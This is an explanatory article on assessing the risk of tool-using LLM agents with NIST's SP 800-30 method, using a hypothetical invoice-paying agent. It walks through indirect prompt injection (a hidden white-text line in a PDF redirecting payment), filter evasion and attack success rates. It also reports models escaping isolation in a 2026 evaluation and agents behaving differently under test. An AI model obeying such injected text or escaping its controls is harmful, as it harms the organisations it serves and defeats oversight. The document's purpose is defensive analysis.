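# NIST-style risk assessment of LLM agents with access to external systems: identity, secrets and policy checks

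## How an LLM agent reaches external systems, and what can go wrong

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model itself produces only text. The agent can reach a mailbox, a database or a bank account because the software around the model holds credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity to other systems) and somebody has attached permissions to them. A mistake by an agent can therefore delete a file or send money. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) ask what authority the model had at the time of each weakness, because text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot may be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

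The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes much of the country's computer-security guidance, bases its method for assessing that risk on estimates of how likely each harmful event is and how much damage it would do. NIST's work on agents' identities and permissions is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project of NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) and lists many open questions. The centre still takes comments through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of September 29, 2026 requires US agencies to use in place of "AI", the term on older NIST pages. The statutory meaning is unchanged. The order's text appears in Hindustan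 Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Much of what a designer can apply today comes from older security practice, some of it fifty years old, and the hard part is finding where its assumptions don't hold for agents.

### The invoice agent

Suppose an employee, Dana, uses an invoice agent. The agent reads a shared mailbox that gets 200 messages a day, 250 days a year, or 50,000 a year. It looks up orders and the supplier file, which is the company's record of its suppliers and where to pay them, and it can create payments through a bank's interface. Most suppliers' emails are honest, but they are all untrusted because anyone who knows the address can write to the mailbox.

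In joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. Paying bills is not such a task, so anyone who builds an agent to do it has even more reason to restrict its access.

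### One tool call, step by step

Dana asks the agent to pay the invoices that arrived today, provided each matches an order. The agent's software sends the model a longer text, called the context, which contains her request, the standing instructions of the operator (whoever runs the agent) and a description of every tool the model may ask for. Each description gives the tool's name, what it does and what arguments it takes. In this example, the tools read mail, find an order, find a supplier and create a payment.

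The model takes in context and produces output. To use anything outside itself, it outputs a tool call, which is a structured request for the surrounding software to run a function or call a service, such as "read mail" with today's date as its argument. The call is text in an agreed format and has no effect until the software acts on it. The software parses the call and rejects it if the format is wrong. Otherwise, it finds the service that the tool name refers to, attaches a credential and sends the request over the network.

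The mail server checks the credential, looks up what its holder may do, and returns the messages. The software adds them to the existing context and runs the model again on all of it. Booth and colleagues stress that an agent may fetch tools and resources for the model many times before it gives an answer. Dana's request needs at least three more rounds: one to find the order, one to find the supplier, and one to create the payment, with a payee, an account number and an amount as arguments. The software also adds the bank's confirmation to the context, and the model uses it to write its report to Dana.

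Many agents make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for finding and calling external tools and data sources. MCP handles permissions with OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens that let one program use another service within set limits. The sequence of events stays the same under MCP, but an agent can discover new tools while it runs, from a server that an outside party may control. The tool descriptions from that server also enter the agent's context. According to the Australian guidance, models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model in its results.

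A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between components that different parties control or that deserve different levels of trust. Dana's payment crosses five trust boundaries.

| Trust boundary | What crosses it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dana to the agent's software | A request in ordinary language | Somebody else uses Dana's session, or Dana asks for something her own role does not allow |
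| Software to model | The assembled context | A supplier's words sit beside Dana's and the operator's, with only labels to tell them apart |
| Model to software | A tool call | A well-formed call names the wrong account or amount |
| Software to external service | The call plus a credential | A thief copies the credential, or it permits far more than this call needs |
| External service to context | Emails, records, confirmations | An email contains text meant to steer the next call |

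Conventional accounting software has most of these boundaries too, but it has no component that reads a stranger's prose and then writes the payment request. Its programmers decided in advance which field of which record supplies the account number, whereas the agent's model picks the number each time from whatever is in its context.

### What the bank checks

When the payment request arrives, the bank's system must handle authentication and authorization separately. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that established much of the field's vocabulary, defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is a person, program or agent to which a system can attach an identity and permissions. The tutorial adds that this makes the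 principal the unit of accountability, so when something goes wrong, the records can be traced to a principal.

For the invoice agent, authentication confirms that the token on the request is genuine and belongs to the agent, or to Dana if the agent uses her login (which makes the records much less useful). Authorization confirms that the token's holder may create payments. Both checks can be correct and the payment can still go to a criminal, because neither one verifies that the payment is what Dana intended. The bank also cannot tell whether the account number came from the supplier file or from an email that arrived ten minutes earlier.

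### Prompt injection

Attackers usually exploit that gap through prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that gets the model to follow instructions its user or operator did not give. Natanzi and Tang distinguish it from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies. An injected instruction need not violate any such policy; for example, "Use the account number below" is harmless in most emails.

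In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the agent. The Australian guidance describes a similar case, in which a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to patch all machines and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow the deletion even when the request comes from someone outside the privileged IT group. Dana is the only person who types to the invoice agent, so direct injection matters to her company mainly if somebody takes over her account.

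In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into content that the agent will later fetch, such as a web page, a support ticket, a code repository, a PDF or an email. The attacker needs no access to the agent itself. Suppose an email arrives with a PDF invoice that quotes a real order number. A line for automated readers, in white type on a white page at the foot of the PDF, says that the supplier has changed banks, that the supplier file is out of date, and that the payment should go to the account given there. Dana would never notice the line, but if the software extracts the PDF's text, the model receives it along with the rest. The sender needs only the mailbox's address and can try again with different wording.

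If the agent keeps notes between sessions, such text can affect what it does later. For example, a false account number stored on Monday can end up in a payment on Thursday. Natanzi and Tang list stored memory and tool outputs among the routes an injection can take. They also report that attackers get past filters by changing the script, Unicode characters, word boundaries or language of the text while keeping its meaning, and they consider filtering by wording alone fragile.

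Some harmful emails contain no instruction to the model. For example, an email may falsely state that a supplier's bank details have changed, an old fraud that also fools human clerks. A filter tuned to catch commands would let this email through, though a payment lost to a lie harms the company about as much as one lost to a hidden command. This is a reason to control where the account number in a payment may come from, and to rely less on spotting bad emails.

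An agent can also make wrong payments without being attacked. The Australian guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates to avoid restarts. The agent meets the goal as written, but in a way nobody wanted. Similarly, an invoice agent told to clear the backlog by Friday might match invoices to orders too loosely, or pay a reminder as if it were a new bill.

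### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Databases had a similar problem, which programmers have largely solved. Attackers used to type fragments of SQL, the language of database queries, into web forms, and careless programs pasted those fragments into their own commands. The solution was to send the command and the user's values separately. The database parses the command first and then treats the values only as data, even if one of them contains a command to delete the table.

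A language model has no second channel of that kind. It receives the context as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and computes each new token from the whole sequence. Developers use markers to label the operator's instructions, the user's request and tool results, and they train models to give these parts different weight. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence. They change the odds that the model will act on a given sentence, but no parser enforces them, so they cannot make it impossible.

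The task adds to the difficulty because the agent is supposed to act on what the mail contains. If a supplier writes "please quote reference 4471 with your payment", Dana would want the agent to follow that instruction. Whether the agent should use or disregard a sentence in an email depends on what the sentence means and what its sender is allowed to request. The model makes that judgment through the same statistical process that the attacker's text is meant to influence.

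Better training can reduce how often injections succeed. This protects well against accidents and clumsy attempts, but much less against someone who can rewrite the email until a version works. Booth and colleagues ask which controls help prevent direct and indirect injection, and which can minimise the impact once an injection has occurred. The second question is more useful to anyone who sets an agent's permissions, because an agent without permission to edit the supplier file cannot edit it, whatever text the model has read.

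### Older principles that still apply

Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial also introduced a list of design principles that security engineers still use. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarize each in one line. Three of the principles apply directly to agents.

Under least privilege, a principal gets only the permissions its task needs. The invoice agent needs to read mail and create payments, but not to delete mail or change a supplier's bank details. The Australian guidance gives an email assistant with write access to any inbox as a typical example of excessive permissions. Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because nobody can list in advance every action an open-ended task will require, a difficulty Booth and colleagues include among their open questions.

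Under complete mediation, the system checks every access. The Australian guidance describes a customer-support agent that kept relying on cached permissions. After an attacker took over a third-party scheduling component, the stale approval still allowed access to sensitive account functions that should have required a check for each request. For the invoice agent, the system should check the payee and amount of each payment, and approval of one payment should not carry over to a later one.

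With fail-safe defaults, the system refuses any action that nobody has allowed. If the bank adds direct debits to its interface, the invoice agent should not be able to set one up until somebody adds that function to its list of allowed functions. If the component that checks payments breaks down, the system holds the payments.

Zero trust applies much the same thinking to networks. Companies used to trust any machine inside the corporate network. NIST's Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*, instead calls for each request to be judged by its own identity and circumstances, wherever it comes from. One component decides whether to grant access, and another enforces the decision. The invoice agent may well run on the company's own servers, and the order database might once have accepted its requests for that reason alone. Under zero trust, the agent has to present credentials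 as any outsider would. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises a filing to NIST in which Ericsson, the telecoms company, described agents as "new insiders" under zero trust. The comparison is apt because an insider with valid credentials can still act on false information from an outsider.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers have called that last failure the confused deputy problem since 1988. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) traces the name to an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that translates source code) had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics in a file there. Users could also name a file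 to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing information.

Hardy could find no faulty line of code. A rule against certain file names would not have helped, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there might be legitimate. He attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user who had started it, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves the presenter's right to the object named in it. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, so a user without a ticket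 for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write to it.

The Australian guidance applies Hardy's term to an agent that manages procurement and has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the agent took every action under its trusted identity. Dana's invoice agent is exposed in the same way. The company authorizes it to pay, but the reason for paying a particular account may come from Dana or from a stranger's email, and the request the bank receives does not record which.

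Hardy's remedy only partly works for agents. In the compiler, each statement that wrote to a file had a fixed purpose, so a programmer could attach the right ticket to each. In an agent, the model chooses the tool and its arguments after processing everyone's text together, so an injected email could lead it to use a valid ticket for the wrong payee. A general ticket to create payments would therefore protect Dana's company very little. A ticket to pay one invoice to the account in the supplier file would be much safer, as long as software that the model can't influence issues the ticket and fills in the account.

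## How a NIST risk assessment is applied to an agent

Whether a ticket for a single invoice is worth building depends on how likely a false payment is and how much it would cost Dana's company. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), usually cited as SP 800-30 Revision 1, provides a method for estimating both. It replaced an edition of July 2002, according to Ross's abstract. NIST still publishes Revision 1, although it is about a decade older than LLM agents and has no category for them.

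The method has four steps: prepare for the assessment, conduct it, communicate the results and maintain them. NIST wrote it for US federal agencies, but anyone may use it, and each organisation chooses its own level of detail, scales and templates. This flexibility is useful because several of the method's categories must be broadened to cover an agent.

### Preparing the assessment

The assessor first writes down the assessment's purpose, scope, assumptions, sources of information and method for combining estimates into a level of risk. For Dana's company, the purpose might be to decide whether the invoice agent may create payments without a clerk's approval.

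Setting the scope is the difficult part. NIST allows an assessment of a single information system, but one limited to the agent's software would leave out the mailbox that receives harmful text and the bank that sends the money. NIST also describes assessments of a whole business process. An assessment of the process for paying suppliers would include controls that the agent's developers never see, such as a daily payment limit at the bank.

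The assessor can start from possible attackers, from the losses the company most wants to avoid, or from known weaknesses. NIST warns that the starting point can bias the result and recommends a second pass from a different starting point. Starting from losses makes sense for an agent because its tools and credentials limit what it can do. The list of harmful actions is therefore fairly short, whereas nobody can list every wording of an injected instruction. A second pass that starts from attackers might identify someone the first pass missed, such as a supplier's employee who knows genuine order numbers.

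Each estimate needs a time frame, such as the next year, and a written reason. NIST wants different experts to be able to reach the same result from the same data, and later assessors to be able to repeat the assessment. For an agent, the record should also include the model version, the standing instructions and the list of tools, since changing any of them can change how the agent behaves.

### The agent as a threat source

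A threat source is whatever could cause a harmful event. NIST divides threat sources into four types:

- **Adversarial:** people, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit the organisation's dependence on computers.
- **Accidental:** people who make mistakes in their everyday work.
- **Structural:** equipment or software that fails through ageing, exhausted resources or similar causes.
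- **Environmental:** disasters and failures of outside infrastructure, such as a power cut.

The assessor rates adversaries on capability, intent and targeting (how specifically they aim at this organisation). For other types of threat source, the assessor rates how far the effects would spread.

If the invoice agent misreads an amount, the error is like a clerk's slip, but NIST's accidental threat source type covers only people. The structural type does not fit well either, because the agent has not worn out or run out of resources. NIST offers its taxonomy as a starting point, so the assessor can add an entry for the agent.

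That entry should cover actions the agent isn't authorized to take as well as mistakes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in an internal security evaluation in July 2026 got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that two independent research firms also published technical reports.

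The models in that evaluation were highly capable and ran under reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an office agent would exceed its limits. But it is enough to add the possibility to the list of threat events. NIST grades the relevance of a threat event by who has seen or predicted it. "Confirmed" means that the organization has seen it, "expected" that its peers or partners have, and "anticipated" that a trusted source has reported it. An agent acting beyond its authorization is therefore now at least an anticipated event for any company that uses one. The assessor can rate what the agent is able to do with its tools, and how far the damage would spread, without deciding whether an agent can have intentions.

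A good test record should lower the estimate less for an agent than for conventional software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. They also warn that existing evaluation methods give results that can vary with small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions of use.

### Inputs and permissions

The assessor next lists threat events and the weaknesses that would let them succeed. In an ordinary business system, the assessor would look for places where an attacker could log in, run code or intercept traffic. In an agent, every source of text that reaches the model's context is also an attack channel, so the assessor has to ask who can write to each one. Anyone can write to the invoice mailbox, for example, but only certain staff can edit the supplier file. The assessor should ask the same about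 tool descriptions from MCP servers and the agent's stored notes.

NIST points out that an organisation without database management systems is not exposed to SQL injection. Similarly, an agent that receives no text from outsiders is not exposed to indirect prompt injection by them, so removing an unnecessary input may reduce risk more than filtering it.

NIST prefers to analyse weaknesses together, as a threat scenario, because some of them matter only after an attacker has exploited others. The invoice with a hidden instruction is an example. The fraud succeeds only if the fraudster knows a real order number, the agent uses the false account number, and the bank accepts the payment. Writing out this sequence shows the company several places to interrupt it. The company could make the order number harder to obtain, the agent's software could refuse account numbers from emails, or the bank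 could hold payments to new accounts.

NIST distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a weakness that a threat source could exploit, from a predisposing condition, which makes an event more or less likely to do harm once it has begun. Examples are a building's location in a flood plain, which raises that likelihood, and a computer's lack of a network connection, which lowers it. The permissions an agent needs for its job are also predisposing conditions. The invoice agent cannot do its job without permission to create payments, so that permission is not a flaw to patch, but it does make a successful injection more likely to end in a loss.

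Permissions that an agent doesn't need for its task are better treated as vulnerabilities, because the company can remove them. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, the privileges an organisation assigns to an agent directly determine how much risk the agent can introduce. Permissions can affect both the likelihood and the size of a loss. A list of approved payees reduces the chance that money goes to a criminal, while a payment limit mainly reduces the amount that can be lost. The assessor should record which of these estimates each restriction changes, so that the company doesn't credit a restriction with an effect it doesn't have.

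### Combining two likelihoods

NIST splits likelihood into two estimates. One is the chance that an adversary attempts the event or that an accident occurs. The other is the chance that the event, once begun, does harm. NIST rates both estimates, and impact, on five-level scales.

| Level | Score | Attempt by an adversary, or harm once begun | Error or accident | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | 96–100 | Almost certain | More than 100 times a year | Multiple severe or catastrophic effects |
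| High | 80–95 | Highly likely | 10–100 times a year | A severe or catastrophic effect |
| Moderate | 21–79 | Somewhat likely | 1–10 times a year | A serious effect |
| Low | 5–20 | Unlikely | Less than once a year, but more than once in 10 years | A limited effect |
| Very Low | 0–4 | Highly unlikely | Less than once in 10 years | A negligible effect |

The assessor then combines the two estimates into an overall likelihood. In NIST's example table, the rows show the chance of an attempt or accident and the columns show the chance of harm. Each cell gives the overall likelihood as VL (Very Low), L, M, H or VH (Very High).

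| Attempt or accident | Harm: Very Low | Harm: Low | Harm: Moderate | Harm: High | Harm: Very High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very High** | L | M | H | VH | VH |
| **High** | L | M | M | H | VH |
| **Moderate** | L | L | M | M | H |
| **Low** | VL | L | L | M | M |
| **Very Low** | VL | VL | L | L | L |

If attempts are almost certain but each is unlikely to do harm, the overall likelihood is Moderate. Separating the two estimates is useful for agents because different controls affect each one. Dana's company can do little to stop strangers from writing to its mailbox, but it can do a lot to make their messages less likely to cause harm.

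The table is only one way to combine the two estimates. NIST also allows an organisation to use the higher estimate, the lower, a weighted average, or one of them alone, provided it states its choice. For an agent that reads strangers' emails, there is a good case for assuming that attacks will be attempted and rating only the chance that they cause harm. Almost anyone can write an email, so NIST's expectation that adversaries won't try attacks beyond their capability rules out few attackers here.

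NIST describes the scores as the assessor's judgment based on evidence and experience. They do not combine as probabilities do, even though they look like percentages. Two Moderate estimates combine to Moderate, whereas a 21% chance of an attempt and a 21% chance that the attempt does harm multiply to about 4%, which would be Very Low on the same scale.

### Measured attack success rates

Researchers have measured how often prompt injection works, which is relevant to the second of NIST's estimates. Much of this work uses AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. It gives an agent 97 user tasks to carry out in simulated applications for office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. Each of its 629 security tests combines a user task with an attacker's goal, such as transferring money to the attacker's account, and uses indirect prompt injection to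 pursue that goal.

After each run, software checks the simulated accounts and records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent achieved the attacker's goal. In the original tests, attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases.

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its staff ran AgentDojo on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers (testers who act as attackers) then developed new attacks on a sample of the tasks and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

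Both tests used the same model. If an assessor read those percentages as NIST scores, the chance of harm would rise from Low to High only because the testers had put more work into the attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so neither figure describes a current agent, but the gap between them is a reason to check how much effort testers put into an attack before relying on any success rate.

The institute also repeated attacks, since a model may respond differently to the same text each time. With 25 attempts, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, attacks would have succeeded in nearly all cases within 25 attempts, so the chance must have been much lower in some cases than in others. For Dana's company, the success rate for attacks aimed at payments is more useful than an average that also covers calendar entries.

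Later tests involved many more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition with 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in thirty, but nearly all the agents violated most of the policies under test within 10 to 100 attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on another competition, with 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

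Even the lowest of these rates matters if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 0.5%, this comes to about 39% for 100 attempts and 92% for 500. Dana's mailbox receives 50,000 messages a year, so 500 malicious ones would be only 1% of its traffic. The formula is rough because a text that fails once may keep failing for the same reason, but an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.

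### Why fixed attacks understate the risk

Defenders can train a model on a published set of attacks or write filters for them. The measured attack success rate will then fall, even if the agent remains just as vulnerable to wording that nobody has tried. The published set stays the same, whereas an attacker can study the new defence and write different attacks.

Adversaries who notice a safeguard may delay an attack, choose a less protected target, spend more resources or change their method, which NIST calls threat shifting. A fixed test leaves out these responses. It measures how well a given set of attacks performs, but the company's losses depend on the best attack that a motivated person can find. An attacker who knows the published set can use its strongest attack or invent a better one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks tailored to 12 published defences succeeded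 more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Other features of these tests can overstate the risk. Red-teamers usually see how the agent responded and can adjust their text within minutes, while a fraudster writing to the invoice agent may learn only whether any money arrived. The tests also count an attack as successful once the agent creates the simulated payment, but a real bank might reject the payment or a clerk might notice it. An assessor can therefore treat a rate from fixed attacks as a rough lower limit on how often the model can be misled, then estimate separately how often the company's other controls would prevent a loss. A better approach is to have people attack the actual agent, with its real tools and instructions, and record how many attempts they make.

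### Impact and the level of risk

Impact is the amount of harm an event would do. NIST includes harm to an organisation's operations and assets, to individuals, to other organisations and to the nation. A false payment would cost Dana's company money and leave a genuine supplier unpaid, and it might expose people's bank details. The impact scale uses words such as "limited" and "serious", so the company has to decide what sum of money each word stands for.

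NIST's example matrix, shown here with the same abbreviations, combines impact with the overall likelihood:

| Overall likelihood | Impact: Very Low | Impact: Low | Impact: Moderate | Impact: High | Impact: Very High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very High** | VL | L | M | H | VH |
| **High** | VL | L | M | H | VH |
| **Moderate** | VL | L | M | M | H |
| **Low** | VL | L | L | L | M |
| **Very Low** | VL | VL | VL | L | L |

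In this matrix the risk rating is never higher than the impact rating, so even a near-certain event is a Low risk if each occurrence does limited harm. That could mislead a company that uses agents, because software can repeat a small error many times before anyone notices. If the invoice agent starts paying reminders as though they were new bills, it may do so for every reminder in the day's 200 messages. In such cases, NIST lets the assessor define the event as a series of occurrences and rate the total harm.

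The assessor usually estimates the risk twice, first without the company's controls (inherent risk) and then with them (residual risk). Comparing the two shows how much the company relies on its controls, and therefore how much it could lose if one failed.

### Objections to risk matrices

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argued that matrices of this type can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. The problem is worst where frequent events tend to be mild and rare events severe, and he showed that a matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

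NIST's example matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a company reads the likelihood scores as yearly probabilities, and defines Moderate impact as a loss of $50,000 to $500,000 and High impact as a loss of $500,000 to $5 million. A 20% chance of losing $4.5 million combines Low likelihood with High impact, which the matrix rates as Low risk. A 21% chance of losing $60,000 combines Moderate likelihood with Moderate impact, which it rates as Moderate risk. The expected losses are $900,000 and $12,600, so the company would give priority to a risk about one-seventieth the size of the other.

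Agents are likely to have this mix of risks, with many small mistakes and an occasional large theft, so the objection is serious for them. Cox advised caution and a clear explanation of the judgments behind a matrix, but he did not conclude that everyone should abandon matrices. He also worked out conditions that a better-designed matrix should meet. One is that a very small change in likelihood or impact should not move a risk from the lowest category to the highest.

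NIST acknowledges part of the problem. It cautions that risk assessments are often imprecise, and that a risk near the border between two levels can get a very different priority depending on which level the assessor chooses. Its suggestions include scoring risks from 0 to 100, and ranking risks within a level by their cumulative harm and by whether they would trigger other risks. These steps help sort risks within a level, but they don't correct the example above, where the larger risk is in the lower level.

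Calculating expected losses would correct it, but that requires probabilities, and nobody has reliable ones for an attacker who adapts. NIST warns that a numerical assessment loses much of its rigour when it contains hidden subjective judgments. This is a good reason to use rough categories for likelihood, but a weaker one for impact, because a company usually knows how much money an agent can move. A reasonable compromise is to use the matrix for a first sorting, then compare ranges of loss in money for any risk that is high-impact or close to a category boundary.

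### Communicating and maintaining the results

The assessor gives the results, with the assumptions and uncertainties behind them, to whoever decides whether the agent may operate. NIST suggests that an assessor can show uncertainty by giving a range instead of a single value. The head of finance at Dana's company should also know whether a Low rating came from a month of attacks by skilled testers or from a benchmark result the vendor supplied. The people responsible for the mailbox, the supplier file and the bank connection also need the findings, because a change they make could make an assumption false.

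A risk assessment is valid only for a limited time, and an agent's may become outdated quickly. The model's provider can release a new version, an MCP server can add a tool, or researchers can publish a new attack without any change to an organisation's own software. NIST asks organisations to monitor the most important risk factors and decide in advance what will trigger an update. For an agent, the triggers should include a new model version, a new source of input and a new permission.

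The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving an agent limited access at first, evaluating it continuously, and using the results to decide whether to expand or reduce its access. The invoice agent might spend its first months drafting payments for a clerk to submit. The company could then use its own record of the agent's errors in the next assessment. That record would be better evidence about accidents than any benchmark, but poor evidence about attacks, since attackers may not have tried yet.

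### Newer NIST documents

NIST has since published or started several documents on AI that add to the 2012 method. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) covers a wider range of concerns, including fairness, privacy and safety, and organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the invoice agent, an assessor using it would consider questions that a security assessment can miss, such as who is responsible for a wrong payment and whether the task needs an agent at all. The framework has no likelihood-impact matrix, so an assessor could use it alongside SP 800-30.

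The Generative AI Profile (2024) applies that framework to systems that generate text, images and other content. It describes 12 risks that these systems create or worsen, and suggests actions for each. Its discussion of information security includes direct and indirect prompt injection, so it is a useful source of threat events that the 2012 guide lacks.

The Cyber AI Profile, which NIST released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, connects AI to the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's widely used list of security outcomes. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A company that organises its security work around the framework could use the profile to add the invoice agent to its existing plans.

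None of these documents specifies exactly which controls an agent needs. NIST intends to specify them in overlays to SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, from NIST, describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with supplementary guidance, that results from tailoring a standard baseline. With an overlay for agents, each company would not have to work through the whole catalogue and decide how a control written for employees or servers applies to an agent.

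NIST has not yet published a control overlay for agents. Its project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed use cases, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. On October 20, 2026, it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, in line with the executive order on "super intelligence". As of that update, the project page listed no draft for either agent use case, so for now a company has to select and adapt the controls itself.

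### Guidance from other governments

The joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued in May 2026 is much more specific about agents than SP 800-30, but it has no scoring method. The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, so a company can use the guidance together with NIST's method.

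The guidance recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. SP 800-30 counts the cost of recovery towards impact but does not treat reversibility as a separate factor. For agents, reversibility deserves separate attention. A draft payment and an instant transfer may involve the same amount and account, but a clerk can delete the draft the next morning. An organisation might reasonably let an agent take a fairly risky action if somebody can undo it in time, and require approval for an action that is less likely to go wrong but that nobody can undo.

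The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for harmful interactions between components as well as faults in each one. The method suits the fraudulent payment described earlier, because an assessor who checked each component for defects might find none.

The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, starts from what an agent can do. It traces risk to an agent's components, design and capabilities, and links each source of risk to particular harms and technical controls. For instance, the ability to carry out business transactions brings different risks from the ability to run code. The framework is close to SP 800-30's approach of starting from losses, but much of the list of risks is already prepared for agents.

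The Singapore framework is especially convenient for an organisation with many agents, because the organisation can apply the same analysis to every agent with a given capability. NIST's threat scenarios are better suited to showing how a particular company's mailbox, supplier file and bank combine to produce a loss. Dana's company could use both. If it later let the invoice agent email suppliers, it could use the Singapore framework to help identify the risks of that capability, and the assessor could then rate them on NIST's scales.

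## Giving the agent its own identity

An assessor can rate an agent's permissions only if the agent has its own, and many do not. Dana could set up the invoice agent most quickly by giving it her passwords for the mailbox and the bank, or by running it on her laptop, where she is already logged in. The agent could then do everything Dana can do, and every system it used would record its actions as hers.

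In NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* (August 27, 2026), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that people now commonly give agents their personal and company credentials, even though security staff have always warned against sharing passwords. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used standards for logging in to websites and apps, calls this practice the most pressing security threat to agent systems today in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026).

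### What a company loses with a borrowed login

The foundation's members reported that private equity firms have let AI assistants log in as one of the firm's partners to research mergers and acquisitions in email and SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. They also reported that insurance companies have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The submission gives no names or numbers, and the foundation promotes standards that would replace the practice. The examples are therefore evidence that credential sharing happens in sensitive work, but not of how often.

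The first loss is attribution, the ability to tell who took an action. If a customer disputes a refused claim, the insurer's log lists an adjuster who may never have opened the file. Similarly, Dana could be blamed for a payment she never saw, or blame the agent for one she made herself. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that this matters most in finance and health care, which depend on non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny what it did.

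Sharing a person's account with an agent also weakens monitoring. The OpenID Foundation notes that rate limits and anomaly detection assume one credential belongs to one actor who behaves consistently. If the agent reads 200 messages in three minutes through Dana's account every day, the alarm will go off each time unless somebody raises its threshold. With the higher threshold, a thief copying Dana's mailbox at the same speed would go unnoticed.

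The company also can't give the agent fewer permissions than Dana while they share a login. Dana may need to correct a supplier's bank details, which the invoice agent should never do. And if the agent misbehaves, the company has to change Dana's password and end her sessions, which stops her work too. The foundation wants organisations to be able to revoke an agent's identity immediately without affecting the person's account or other agents.

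Running an agent under a person's local account has much the same effect, even if nobody hands over a password. Operating systems usually assign permissions to the user, and a program the user starts inherits them. This was tolerable for programs such as spreadsheets, which did only what their programmers had written. An agent on Dana's laptop may be able to use her files, open browser sessions and any stored company credentials in ways that depend on what it reads. Fisher and Galluzzo suggest confining local agents to a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. That protects the laptop, but if the sandbox contains Dana's browser session, the agent's requests to her bank still appear to come from her. The foundation therefore recommends that local agents identify themselves separately to company systems instead of reusing the user's session.

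A user can also start sharing credentials with an agent after a careful setup. MCP has a feature called elicitation, through which the user can be asked for more information during a task. NIST warns that such a request could be for a password, which would let the agent impersonate the user. MCP's specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a user in a hurry may answer such a request anyway.

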